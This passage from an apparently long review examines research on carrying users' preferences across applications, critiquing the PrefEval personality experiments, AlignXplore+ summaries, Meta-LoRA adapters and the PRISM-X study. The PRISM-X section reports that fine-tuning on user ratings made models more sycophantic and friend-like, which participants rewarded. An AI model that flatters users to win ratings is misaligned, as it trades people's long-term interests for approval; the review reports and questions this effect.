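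Zhao and colleagues first used PrefEval, an existing set of 1,000 synthetic preferences. Each preference comes with a question and four possible answers, one of which suits the preference. They had every preference and answer scored on the Big Five traits. They then withheld the preference that would settle a question and gave the model other preferences instead.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
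|---|---|
| No preferences | 46.25% |
| Five unrelated preferences tied to different traits | 67.50% |
| Five preferences from other domains tied to the same trait as the question | 82.50% |
| The same five, plus two mismatched preferences | 72.92% |

The matching preferences raised accuracy by 36.25 points. Preferences with no shared trait raised it by 21.25 points, or 59% as much, which Zhao and colleagues call "only slight improvement". These preferences work much like a wrong-person control, since they do not describe any one personality. On that reading, the part of the gain that depends on the trait is 15 points, and adding two mismatched preferences removed almost two-thirds of it.

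It is unclear why unrelated preferences helped so much. PrefEval excludes questions that were too easy, so the right answer is often not the one that would suit most people. Any list of strong preferences may prompt a model to look for an unusual answer.

PrefEval also has few preferences that express low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness or low neuroticism. The detailed results cover only the other six of the ten trait directions, and the overall accuracies are averages over those six.

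### How the dataset creates the link

Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,200 new preferences, with questions and answers, to cover all ten directions. On this dataset, unrelated preferences helped less and matching ones helped more.

| Model | No preferences | Different traits | Same trait | Share of the gain without a matching trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63.00% | 9% |
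| Llama 3 8B | 33.75% | 29.50% | 88.75% | None |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.50% | 63.50% | 97.50% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.00% | 61.50% | 99.25% | 38% |

These results are weaker evidence for personality as a link than they look, because they follow largely from how the researchers made the data. Gemini wrote each preference to express a particular trait. One preference written for high extraversion is enjoying live music only when standing close to the stage. The question is how to get tickets for a festival. The right answer is a pass for the area in front of the stage, and the wrong answers are a reserved seat, a cheap seat far from the crowd and a private lounge.

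The researchers then kept only examples in which the right answer expressed the same trait as the preference and the wrong answers expressed the opposite trait or no clear trait. A model that sees five extraverted preferences therefore only has to choose the extraverted answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the preferences and supplied only trait labels for the user and the answers, Gemini still scored 97.75% and GPT-4o mini 97.25%.

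In the chain calculation, the filter amounts to setting the correlation between trait and choice close to 1, whereas among real people it is often nearer 0.2. An extravert may hate standing at concerts because of a bad back, or love crowded concerts but want quiet holidays. The dataset cannot include such a person, because each of its "users" is a set of five preferences drawn at random from those with the same trait.

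PrefEval is a fairer test, since its preferences and answers existed before the trait labels. But Zhao and colleagues still used the question's trait label to pick the matching preferences, which gives the model a hint about the answer. If the hidden preference is for standing near the stage, the model receives five preferences labelled extraverted. A real assistant would have only what Ruth had happened to reveal, with no label to show which parts applied to concerts.

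### Checks with people and without labels

Zhao and colleagues had 15 annotators take a Big Five test and then judge examples that matched their own dominant trait. When asked which answer best fit the stated preference, the annotators chose the intended one 78.22% of the time. This shows that the examples make sense, but it doesn't test transfer, because the annotators could see the preference.

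In another check, the annotators said whether they themselves preferred the intended answer to the other three, and in 91% of responses they did. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether real people's traits predict their choices, but it lacks a comparison with people who have the opposite trait. If introverts had also preferred most of the "extraverted" answers, the 91% would not be evidence that personality predicts choice.

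A more realistic experiment removed the labels and had the system search a pool of preferences for useful ones. With an ordinary search for similar meanings, Gemma 3 4B scored 30.25%. Zhao and colleagues then trained the search component to treat questions and preferences as similar when they shared a trait, which raised the score to 43%, still 20 points below the result with labels.

It is also unclear what the trained search learned. A question about festival tickets should not reveal whether the person asking likes crowds. If the search finds an extravert's preferences from the question alone, it is probably because the wording hints at what kind of person would ask. With a real user, that information should come from the user's history.

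Zhao and colleagues also asked Gemma to name the trait that a stated preference expressed. It recognized every preference that expressed a high level of a trait, but at most 40% of those that expressed a low level. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models less likely to describe users in unflattering terms. A model with this bias could read a year of Ruth's disorganized emails and still plan her holiday as if she were well organized.

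## Carrying a written summary of preferences from one application to another

An assistant can write down what Ruth likes and pass the text to another application, without first reducing her to a few trait scores. A film service's vector for Ruth is useless to a music service, because each service learned its own set of numbers, but any language model can use a sentence such as "prefers practical advice with examples". Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* and introduce AlignXplore+, a model that writes such summaries.

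A written summary removes a technical barrier because a second application can read and use it. The evidence on whether the preferences still hold in that application is much weaker.

### How AlignXplore+ learns to write summaries

AlignXplore+ represents every history as a series of choices, each with a context, a chosen item and a rejected item. On a news site, the chosen item might be an article the user clicked and the rejected item one the user ignored. In a conversation, the context is a post and the items are two possible replies. The training data come from three datasets: Amazon book histories, news clicks from MIND, and AlignX, which contains Reddit posts with preferred and rejected replies.

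The researchers first used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to produce example summaries:

1. **Generate.** The model receives part of a user's history and one later choice, and summarizes the preferences that bear on that choice. It sees both options but not which one the user took. It does this for up to five later choices.
2. **Check.** The model tries to predict each choice from its summary. The researchers discard summaries that lead to a wrong prediction.
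3. **Merge.** If at least three summaries survive, the model combines them into one. The researchers keep the result only if it predicts at least 80% of the choices.

Liu and colleagues tie each summary to a later choice because models otherwise tend to write something generic or focus too much on one aspect of the user. But they used only choices that a small model trained on the same kind of data had predicted with at least 90% probability, so the examples explain people's most predictable decisions.

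This produced 540,716 training examples, of which 60% came from books, 38% from news and less than 2% from AlignX. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these examples and then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training favors those that score best.

This stage used a pruned set of 112,161 examples, selected by comparing a small model before and after training on the prediction task and keeping the examples where training had helped most. The book examples also had to be moderately hard for the trained small model, while the news and AlignX examples had to be easy enough that it gave the right answer a probability of at least 98%.

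A summary P earns a reward equal to the probability that another model, using P, gives to the user's real choice:

r(P) = p(chosen over rejected | P, context)

Suppose Ruth asks how to clean a keyboard and prefers a list of steps to a chatty anecdote. Given the summary "prefers short, practical answers", the other model assigns 0.70 to the list, so the reward is 0.70. AlignXplore+ then sees more of her history and writes four updated summaries, which earn 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 on a later choice, or 0.75 on average. The cumulative reward for the early summary adds a discounted share of that average:

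R(P) = r(P) + γ · (average reward of the updated summaries)

With an illustrative discount γ of 0.5, this gives 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.075. The extra term favors summaries that are a good basis for later updates. When Liu and colleagues removed it, accuracy with updated summaries fell by 0.5 to 2.6 points, depending on the type of test.

Both parts of the reward concern choices from the same history. A summary of Ruth's book purchases is rewarded for predicting another book purchase, never a news click, and the datasets have no links between their users. This stage never rewards a summary for working in a different setting, although Liu and colleagues describe it as optimizing transferability.

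### Results within each setting

AlignXplore+ averaged 75.10% on nine benchmarks, compared with 73.58% for the best of the larger models, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table compares AlignXplore+ with two simpler options. In every column, ordinary Qwen3-8B made the final choice or wrote the final answer.

| Benchmark | Full history, no summary | Summary by ordinary Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
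|---|---|---|---|
| MIND news (in training data) | 63.03% | 66.10% | 71.36% |
| Amazon books (in training data) | 84.05% | 84.68% | 86.39% |
| AlignX replies (in training data) | 59.63% | 62.73% | 75.03% |
| MovieLens films | 88.57% | 75.13% | 75.80% |
| PersonaMem conversations | 61.40% | 54.36% | 58.08% |
| Replies differing in informativeness | 46.84% | 75.08% | 78.07% |
| Replies differing in style | 42.33% | 87.50% | 86.33% |
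| Replies differing in expertise | 38.33% | 83.50% | 82.50% |
| HiCUPID, written answers | 47.02% | 60.05% | 62.42% |
| Average | 59.02% | 72.12% | 75.10% |

Most of the benefit comes from summarizing at all. The special training added an average of 3 points, with 6.4 on the three benchmarks in its training data and 1.3 on the other six. The paper calls those six "out-of-domain" because they were new to the model. But each person's history came from the same benchmark as the choice to be predicted, so the average on those six measures how well AlignXplore+ summarizes unfamiliar data, not how well preferences transfer from one benchmark to another.

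On films, the same model predicted choices almost 13 points better from the full history than from the summary, probably because a summary like "likes mainstream thrillers" omits which thrillers. TALLRec, a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to work on full histories, reached 97.90% on films and also beat the summaries on news and books.

Summaries of conversations also work less well without the replies the user rejected. Removing those replies lowered accuracy on AlignX from 75.03% to 63.76%. Many real applications don't have them, because they record only what people chose.

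### One summary, several models

Liu and colleagues gave the same summaries to two other models. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover the eight benchmarks other than HiCUPID.

| Model using the information | Full history, no summary | Summary by ordinary Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
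| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.0% | 71.9% | 76.4% |

This is good evidence that text is portable between models. AlignXplore+ kept its lead of 3 to 4.5 points over ordinary summaries with models that had played no part in its training. (The lead did not extend to every benchmark. On films with Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives the ordinary summaries 73.20% in one place and 74.20% in another, so AlignXplore+, at 73.96%, was either just ahead or just behind.)

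The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, gained the least from a summary instead of the full history. Its 72.0% average with full histories includes 21.9% on PersonaMem, which looks more like a failure to handle the input than a lack of information. On the other seven benchmarks, it averaged 79.2% with full histories and 78.0% with AlignXplore+ summaries. For more capable models, summaries may therefore be more useful for saving space and moving information between companies than for improving accuracy.

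### Whose preferences crossed from dialogue to news?

Liu and colleagues ran their cross-domain test on pairs of different people with similar histories, although they describe it as using a summary "for the same user in a completely different domain". They converted every history in MIND and AlignX to a vector, picked the 1,000 most similar pairs of one MIND user and one AlignX user, and swapped the test questions within each pair. They then used a summary of the AlignX user's preferred replies to predict which article the MIND user had clicked, and vice versa. Every question had two options, so guessing gives 50%.

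| Source and target | TALLRec | Summary by ordinary Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to news | 49.90% | 57.90% | 74.90% |
| News to replies | 49.80% | 50.40% | 51.10% |

In effect, this is a wrong-person control in which the other person is unusually similar to the user. The 74.90% result shows that a model can often predict what someone will click from the interests of a similar user, probably because the two share subjects. If one user discusses American elections and the other reads about them, "follows US politics" describes both. Liu and colleagues attribute the result partly to "shared topical spaces", which the matching ensured.

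The score is higher than the 71.36% that AlignXplore+ achieved on MIND with people's own histories. The two sets of questions differ, so this does not mean that a stranger's history is better. The matched readers may have narrower interests, which are easier to predict.

Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on these questions with no summary, with a random stranger's summary, or with the reader's own news history, so we don't know how much of the benefit of that history the summary retains, or how much of the gain depends on the summary describing that particular reader. AlignXplore+ had also trained on more than 230,000 examples from MIND, so part of its 17-point lead over ordinary Qwen3-8B may come from having learned what kind of summary helps to predict news clicks.

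A news site could not use this method for a new reader, because finding a similar AlignX user requires the reader's news history. A site that already had that history would not need the similar user's history.

In the other direction, an accuracy of 51.10% on 1,000 questions is indistinguishable from guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that clicks contain too little information to predict preferences between replies. But *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists AI as the source of the rankings in AlignX, so they may not reflect any person's preferences. Failing to predict them is therefore weak evidence about whether a real person's reading habits can predict which replies they prefer.

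Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could only simulate transfer by combining existing datasets. Researchers could test real transfer with the Amazon histories in MemoryCD by using a summary of a shopper's electronics reviews to predict the same shopper's ratings of kitchen products.

### Two people in one summary

Another test mixed unrelated interests into one history. For AlignX, Liu and colleagues inserted film choices from a randomly selected MovieLens user. For HiCUPID, they combined conversations about different topics. They report that AlignXplore+ continued to outperform the comparison models as the share of added material grew. The test questions concerned only the original interest, so a good summary had to keep that interest clear despite the added material. This is useful when histories are messy, but the test never required a model to use the film choices to predict anything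 about the replies.

One risk for transfer is that summarizing by common themes can easily make someone's preferences seem more general than they are. In one published example, AlignXplore+ saw political replies from AlignX mixed with films from MovieLens and wrote that the user favored "substance over sensationalism in both entertainment and political discourse". The replies and films came from different users, so the common theme was a coincidence.

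In another example, AlignXplore+ concluded from a history of political replies that the user "consistently rejects items involving humor". Yet one of the replies the user preferred was a joke about a campaign website that told people to vote on "February 23th". Liu and colleagues cite this joke when they criticize an earlier version of their model for the same overgeneralization. When they left out the rejected replies, AlignXplore+ described the same user as comfortable with sarcastic criticism of Donald Trump. A film service that received only the first description might stop recommending comedies.

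### Adapting a model's weights

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, from August 2026, combines text with changes to the model itself. It uses a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which is a small set of added weights. A language model processes text by multiplying vectors by large matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix W unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

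W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At the rank used here (16), B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

Even a small adapter can learn the wrong pattern from five examples, so the researchers use meta-learning, which trains a good starting point for later learning. In each practice round, the system adjusts the adapter on a few examples from one user in one domain, then answers other questions from that user and domain. The researchers then update the starting point so that the same kind of adjustment works better next time.

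A penalty also keeps the adapter close to its starting point when evidence is scarce. Its strength is

γ = (1 + H) / K

where K is the number of examples and H, between 0 and 1, measures how uncertain the model is about the answers in them. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount in AlignXplore+.) If H is 0.25, the strength is 1.25 with one example and 0.25 with five, so five examples can move the adapter further.

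The system separates what it knows about the user from what it knows about the domain:

- The user part is a text summary of the person's history in other domains.
- The domain part is a vector that the model processes like an extra word in the prompt. It represents how conversations in the new domain usually work, and the system assembles it from similar domains in the training data.

Unlike in AlignXplore+, the model that writes the user summary is trained on transfer between domains. Training hides one domain at a time and rewards summaries that make a personalized answer in the hidden domain more likely relative to a generic one. It also rewards summaries that don't reveal which domains they came from, which should discourage the model from copying preferences that apply only to one topic.

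The only personal information carried from one domain to another is therefore text. The adapter starts out the same for everyone. The system learns Ruth's adjustment from her examples in the new domain, then discards it.

### Results on new domains

The main experiment trained the system on ten domains from HiCUPID and tested it on five others, with five examples from each new domain. The win rate, which is the share of responses that an automatic judge preferred to the benchmark's reference answers, was 79.4% in the training domains, 76.9% in politics, 75.1% in beauty, 73.6% in finance, 71.0% in music and 69.5% in food.

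The 47.9% reduction mentioned earlier compares Meta-LoRA's drop in win rate between training and new domains with the smallest drop among competing methods, 11.44 points. Meta-LoRA's reported drop is 5.98 points, but the published win rates imply 6.18, which would make the reduction 46%. The win rates on new domains are a more direct comparison, averaging 73.2% for Meta-LoRA and 63.4% for PROPER, the strongest competitor there.

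Another experiment added the components one at a time. These are average win rates on the five new domains:

| Examples from the new domain | Text summary only | Text and domain vector | Full system with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Five | 59.3% | 63.4% | 73.2% |

The adapter added only half a point without examples from the new domain, which is within the variation between runs. It added almost 10 points with five examples, so it mainly helps with learning quickly from the new domain. Only the result without examples counts as cross-domain accuracy under the definition used so far.

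### Generated users and real ones

In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants*, Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025) created HiCUPID's 1,500 artificial users and gave each user one preference in each of 25 areas, such as liking soccer in sports. GPT-4o wrote the conversations that hint at these preferences. The researchers drew the preferences area by area, so the procedure gives no reason to expect a user's taste in music to predict their taste in food. Each user also has a profile with an age, gender, personality, occupation and income, which could help in any domain. Some questions require combining the profile with a preference.

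The design may explain why examples from the new domain helped so much. Each user has only one food preference, so five food examples could easily reveal the preference a test question is about.

The results for users with no history also suggest that win rates measure more than personalization. Meta-LoRA won 43.5% of comparisons for these users, while the next best method won 20.7%. No personal preferences could have carried over, so the judge must have preferred Meta-LoRA's answers for other reasons.

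The second benchmark, LaMP-QA, is closer to real use. According to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), each example contains a user's question, their earlier questions, their account of what they wanted to know and a list of points that a good answer should cover. With five examples from the new domain, Meta-LoRA won 69.9% of comparisons on parenting questions and 67.8% on interpersonal questions, compared with 59.6% and 59.1% for PROPER.

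This is better evidence that the method works outside an artificial dataset, but the experiment had no wrong-person control, and a language model judged the answers instead of the people who asked the questions. The model's scores correlated at 0.868 with those of human assessors on 100 examples. Zhang and colleagues compared user attributes extracted from real and synthetic conversations and found that real histories are also harder to summarize.

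### Text or weights

Ruth can inspect a summary but not an adapter, and Meta-LoRA acknowledges that its domain vector is not readable either. However, she can correct a mistake in the summary only if she notices it, and a claim that is true of her work emails may look right until another application uses it to plan her holiday.

Text is also far more portable than an adapter. Liu and colleagues used the same summaries with three models without changing them. Meta-LoRA's learned weights could not be transferred from Llama 3 to Qwen3-8B, so the switch required training new adapters and a new component for producing the domain vector. The method still worked well after retraining, with a win rate of 70.9% on new domains. Using an adapter also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that offers only a chat interface does not provide.

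Liu and colleagues used 64 graphics processors for reinforcement learning, but the resulting model can summarize anyone's history, and each application then has to process only a paragraph of text. AlignXplore+ can also update an existing summary without rereading the whole history, though its average score was lower when it processed histories in two halves (73.17%) than all at once (75.10%).

Meta-LoRA used two processors for training. It took 3.42 seconds to adapt to five examples and answer, and 2.45 seconds to answer without adapting. Its adapter for Llama 3 has about 6.8 million numbers, or 27 megabytes at the precision used in training, so storing one for each user and domain would take much more space than storing a written paragraph.

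A written summary drops details, as the film results show, whereas an adapter can pick up patterns that are hard to describe. This may be part of why DITTO's emails were better than those generated from prompts that people had written for themselves. But an adapter can just as easily learn incidental features of its few training examples, and nobody can check for this by reading it.

The Meta-LoRA experiments come closest to comparing written summaries with adapters directly, but they put the summaries at a disadvantage. They used five new examples to update the adapter but left the user summary unchanged. A fairer comparison would also update the summary from those examples, and AlignXplore+ is already designed to make such updates.

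## Learning from rated chatbot answers and testing on new conversations two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalized model with the people whose preferences it had learned, which the AlignXplore+ and Meta-LoRA studies did not do. The researchers trained the model on ratings that people had given to chatbot answers in 2023, then asked 530 of the same people to compare it with three other models in 2025. The participants preferred the personalized model to an ordinary one, but they liked a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings almost as much.

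### The same people in 2023 and 2025

The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the British and American censuses. Each participant described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, then held several conversations with chatbots. Some conversations could be about anything, some had to be about the participant's values, and some had to be about a controversial subject.

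Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two answers at every later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

The returning participants held four conversations in September 2025. Three had the same instructions as before, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which was not a PRISM domain. In each conversation, participants wrote one opening message, saw an answer from each of four models and picked their favorite. They then chatted with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. Participants did not know which model was which, and the researchers shuffled the models' positions.

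The four models were:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B, as its developer Meta released it.
- **Pooled:** the same model, fine-tuned on all the PRISM ratings together.
- **Personalized:** the same model, fine-tuned on the same ratings with a record of who gave each one.
- **Profile-prompted:** an ordinary Llama model with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

The base model is the no-context baseline, and the pooled model is a strong population baseline. The test requires only modest transfer, since both the source and the target are short chatbot answers. The questions and the date changed, as did the subject in one conversation out of four.

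### How P-DPO separates one person from the crowd

The personalized model used P-DPO, a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). It extends direct preference optimization, the training method behind DITTO, by telling the model whose preference it is learning. For a prompt x, a preferred answer w, a rejected answer l and a person u, the loss on one comparison is

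D(u) = −log σ(β · log[π(w|x,u) / π_ref(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x,u) / π_ref(l|x)])

This is DITTO's loss with u added to the model in training, π. The frozen copy, π_ref, knows nothing about the person. (The constant β does the job that α did in DITTO's formula.) P-DPO calculates this loss twice for each comparison, once for the real person and once for a generic user u₀, and combines the results:

loss = α · D(u) + (1 − α) · D(u₀)

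The first term trains the **user embedding**, a set of ten vectors that the system places before the prompt, where they act like ten extra words. The system builds each person's embedding by mixing ten shared components and learns only the proportions, so it stores only ten numbers specific to Ruth.

The second term uses all participants' comparisons to train the **generic embedding**, which is the same for everyone. This embedding therefore picks up the preferences that most participants share, and the model can use it for people who have never rated anything.

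The **weight α** sets how much the model learns from the personal version of each comparison. At 1, it would learn only from that version, and at 0 it would learn nothing about individuals. Kirk and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose Ruth chose a short answer where most people would choose a long one. With her embedding, the model favors the short answer by a margin of 1 (the value inside σ). With the generic embedding, it favors the long answer by the same margin. The two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average to a combined loss of 0.81. Training can reduce the first loss by adjusting Ruth's ten numbers. The second is harder to reduce because other people's comparisons pull the generic embedding towards long answers.

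Both terms also adjust weights that all users share, so a taste that nearly everyone has doesn't need to appear in anyone's embedding.

The pooled model learned from the same comparisons using ordinary DPO, without u. Its answers must be a compromise when two people ask the same thing but want different answers. But Kirk and colleagues point out that it can still fit individuals to some extent, because people with different tastes often ask different questions. If Ruth mostly asks practical questions, and people who ask practical questions mostly like short answers, the pooled model can give her answers she likes without any information about who she is.

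### What the participants preferred

| Model | Favorite after one answer | Rating compared with base | The same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Profile-prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 |

The pooled model achieved 75% of the personalized model's gain in ratings without using anyone's identity. The remaining gap of 1.46 points on a 100-point scale was statistically significant. The gap in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the rankings after the full conversations, the personalized model beat the pooled one in 51% of pairings (interval 49% to 53%).

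The personalized model's 1.46-point lead over the pooled model also depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model produced more of these than the others. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically in their main analysis and tried several alternatives. Their published estimates imply that the lead falls to 0.90 points if the analysis excludes every conversation with an error, 0.68 if it excludes every set of four conversations that contains one, and 0.41 if it excludes every participant who saw one. The personalized model's lead over the base model stays at about 6.2 points in all three versions. The gap in first choices between the personalized and pooled models roughly doubles in the first version and hardly changes in the other two. The personalized model may therefore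 have a real but probably small advantage over the pooled one.

Kirk and colleagues do not report a wrong-person control, such as asking participants to compare the personalized model's responses with those it produces using a stranger's embedding or the generic one. Without such a test, even the small gap might come from another difference in training, such as the ten extra vectors, rather than from the information about the person in those vectors.

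### Longer, more specific and more flattering

Most of what transferred was preferences that users shared, and the preference for longer answers is the easiest to measure. The opening answers of both fine-tuned models averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the profile-prompted one. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by a factor of 1.57.

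GPT-5.4 also scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised three of them: specificity, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each. Multiplying each change by its link to ratings gives a rough idea of how much it contributed:

| Feature | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
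|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.24 |
| Length of conversation, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.90 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

The products add up to about 6 points, and the two fine-tuned models scored on average 6.9 points above the other two, so these four features could account for most of their advantage. The calculation assumes that the features caused the higher ratings, which correlations cannot establish. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people may reward flattery and friendliness in a short trial but be worse off for them over months of use.

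Adjusting for length cut the personalized model's lead over the base model from 5.78 to 3.26 points. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that individual embeddings capture preferences beyond a liking for long answers. A comparison with the base model can't establish this, because the adjustment wouldn't remove the effect of a general liking for specific or flattering answers. The gap between the personalized and pooled models is more relevant, and it shrank to 0.72 points. The original gap had a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 0.72 could easily be noise. In the final rankings, the two fine-tuned models had the same advantage over the base model after adjusting for length.

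The adjustment may remove too much, however. People write more to a model they enjoy, so their preference causes some of the conversation's length. First choices avoid this problem because participants made them after one answer. In those choices, the personalized model kept a slim advantage over the base model, with 14% higher odds of being chosen, while the pooled model's advantage almost disappeared (2%). This is the study's best evidence that an effect specific to individual users remained.

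Individual training may have added so little for several reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned with the same topics and style as in 2023, so the pooled model was already adapted to them. The personalized model also had only about 46 ratings per person to learn from, and little space to store what it learned. All the models were instructed to answer in around 50 words, which left less room for answers to differ. A longer history and longer answers might show a larger benefit.

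### Emotional wellbeing, the new subject

Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the fine-tuned models' advantage in the wellbeing conversations and their advantage elsewhere. The ratings for each kind of conversation, calculated from their published estimates, also show where personalization helped beyond pooling:

| Conversation | Personalized compared with base | Pooled compared with base | Gap |
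|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | +3.74 | +3.99 | −0.25 |
| Values | +6.69 | +4.88 | +1.81 |
| Controversy | +7.46 | +4.73 | +2.73 |
| Emotional wellbeing (new) | +5.26 | +3.70 | +1.56 |

Both models kept most of their advantage on the new subject. A preference for specific, friendly answers should carry over easily from politics to stress, so this result is consistent with the transfer of common preferences. The gap between the two models also stayed at about its average size.

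Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the pattern in the last column could be chance. But it is plausible, because people disagree more about what makes a good answer on abortion than on how to cook rice, and knowing the person helps a model more when people disagree.

The share of the possible advantage that carried over is unknown because no model was trained on people's earlier wellbeing conversations. Such a model might have done much better on this subject, which would mean that only a small part of the possible advantage carried over.

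### Stable statements, unhelpful profiles

After the conversations, participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of the 530, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When invited to edit their statements, 46.8% did so, mostly with small changes.

This suggests that stated preferences last, but agreeing with one's own words is an easy test to pass, especially when the words are general. Many participants had asked for an AI that is honest, unbiased or polite, and most people would endorse that request even if it came from a stranger.

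Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give a rough idea of how general these statements are. They had a language model describe PRISM users from their choices, then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each description strongly matched what a user had asked for in the survey. With the largest model they tried, descriptions matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement 46% to 47% of the time. The descriptions contained some information specific to the user, but most of the matches would also have occurred with a randomly chosen user.

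Kirk and colleagues used such information in the profile-prompted model. For some participants, the model was given only demographics, such as age, gender and employment. For others, it was also given their 2023 statement and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. Unlike the summaries from AlignXplore+, the GPT-4o summaries had not been optimized to predict choices. Participants picked the profile-prompted model less often than the base model, and the richer profiles did not clearly perform better than demographics alone.

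Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this disadvantage to shorter answers. After they adjusted for length, it vanished in first choices and final rankings and fell from 3.61 to 1.96 points in ratings. Some profiles may have caused the shorter answers. One published example describes a man who tends to reject "overly verbose" responses, and a model that follows such a profile will write less, even though participants generally chose longer answers. But this can't be the full explanation, since demographics alone did no better.

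The size of the model may matter more. Half the participants used a profile-prompted model based on Llama 8B, like the other three models in the study, and half used one based on the larger Llama 70B. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the versions as minimal and combine the two, but the 70B versions scored 6.0 points below the 8B versions. The 8B versions scored about 1 point below the base model and the 70B versions about 7 points below it, according to the published estimates.

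The study did not test a 70B model without a profile, so it is unclear whether participants disliked the profiles or the way Llama 70B writes short answers. In the fairer comparison, between 8B models, profiles made little difference to ratings, so the evidence against profiles is weaker than the headline result suggests. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and did not optimize their prompts, and that prompting probably works better in leading commercial systems.

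### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographics, description of their values and 2023 statement. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

The model strengths estimated from simulated users correlated with those from the human rankings at 0.99 when GPT-4o read real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. With only four models, such a high correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be with more models. When GPT-4o read real conversations, it also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

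The researchers measured accuracy for individuals with Kendall's τ, which PerRecBench also uses. Four models form six pairs. If Ruth ranks the models A, B, C, D and the simulation ranks them B, A, D, C, the two rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. For the ceiling, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

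The table adds a population baseline that Kirk and colleagues do not report. It predicts the same order for everyone, with personalized first, then pooled, base and profile-prompted. The baseline's scores are estimates from the published win rates.

| Prediction | Average τ | Correct favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Same order for everyone | About 0.18 | About 31% |
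| Simulated user, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A simulated user that held its own conversations therefore predicted a person's full ranking less accurately than the average order, which requires no information about the person. Simulated users did better when they read the real conversations, particularly at picking the favorite. The profile may have contributed little to this improvement, since anyone who reads the four conversations can see which one went badly.

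(The simulation did not know which model was which, so it had to discover the average order from the answers. But a system that has discovered only what people in general like is not simulating Ruth.)

The ceiling is also less demanding than one based on repeated sessions, because participants rated and ranked the same conversations minutes apart. Even so, their ratings and rankings gave different favorites almost a third of the time.

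GPT-4o was more accurate overall than for individuals partly because some of its errors cancelled out. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Real participants showed only a slight bias, towards the last position. Because the researchers shuffled the order, each model benefited from GPT-4o's bias about equally often, so the bias had little effect on the overall ranking, but it could easily determine which model came first for any one person.

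The simulated users also flattered the chatbot more than the people they represented did, repeated details from their profiles, and wrote polished messages where people wrote fragments. They preferred familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, and avoided abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Compared with people's conversations, theirs varied least on emotional wellbeing. Giving the simulated users the participant's real opening message did not noticeably improve their accuracy.

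GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since trained models specifically to simulate users. The study's results are still a reason for caution when the only evidence that a system has learned someone's preferences comes from simulated users, such as the models that judge personalized reports.

### Predicting one person's next choice

A more recent attempt to predict individual PRISM users comes from Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*. Their system does not train on the user. It keeps five competing explanations of what the user wants, written in plain language, and changes its confidence in each as the user makes choices:

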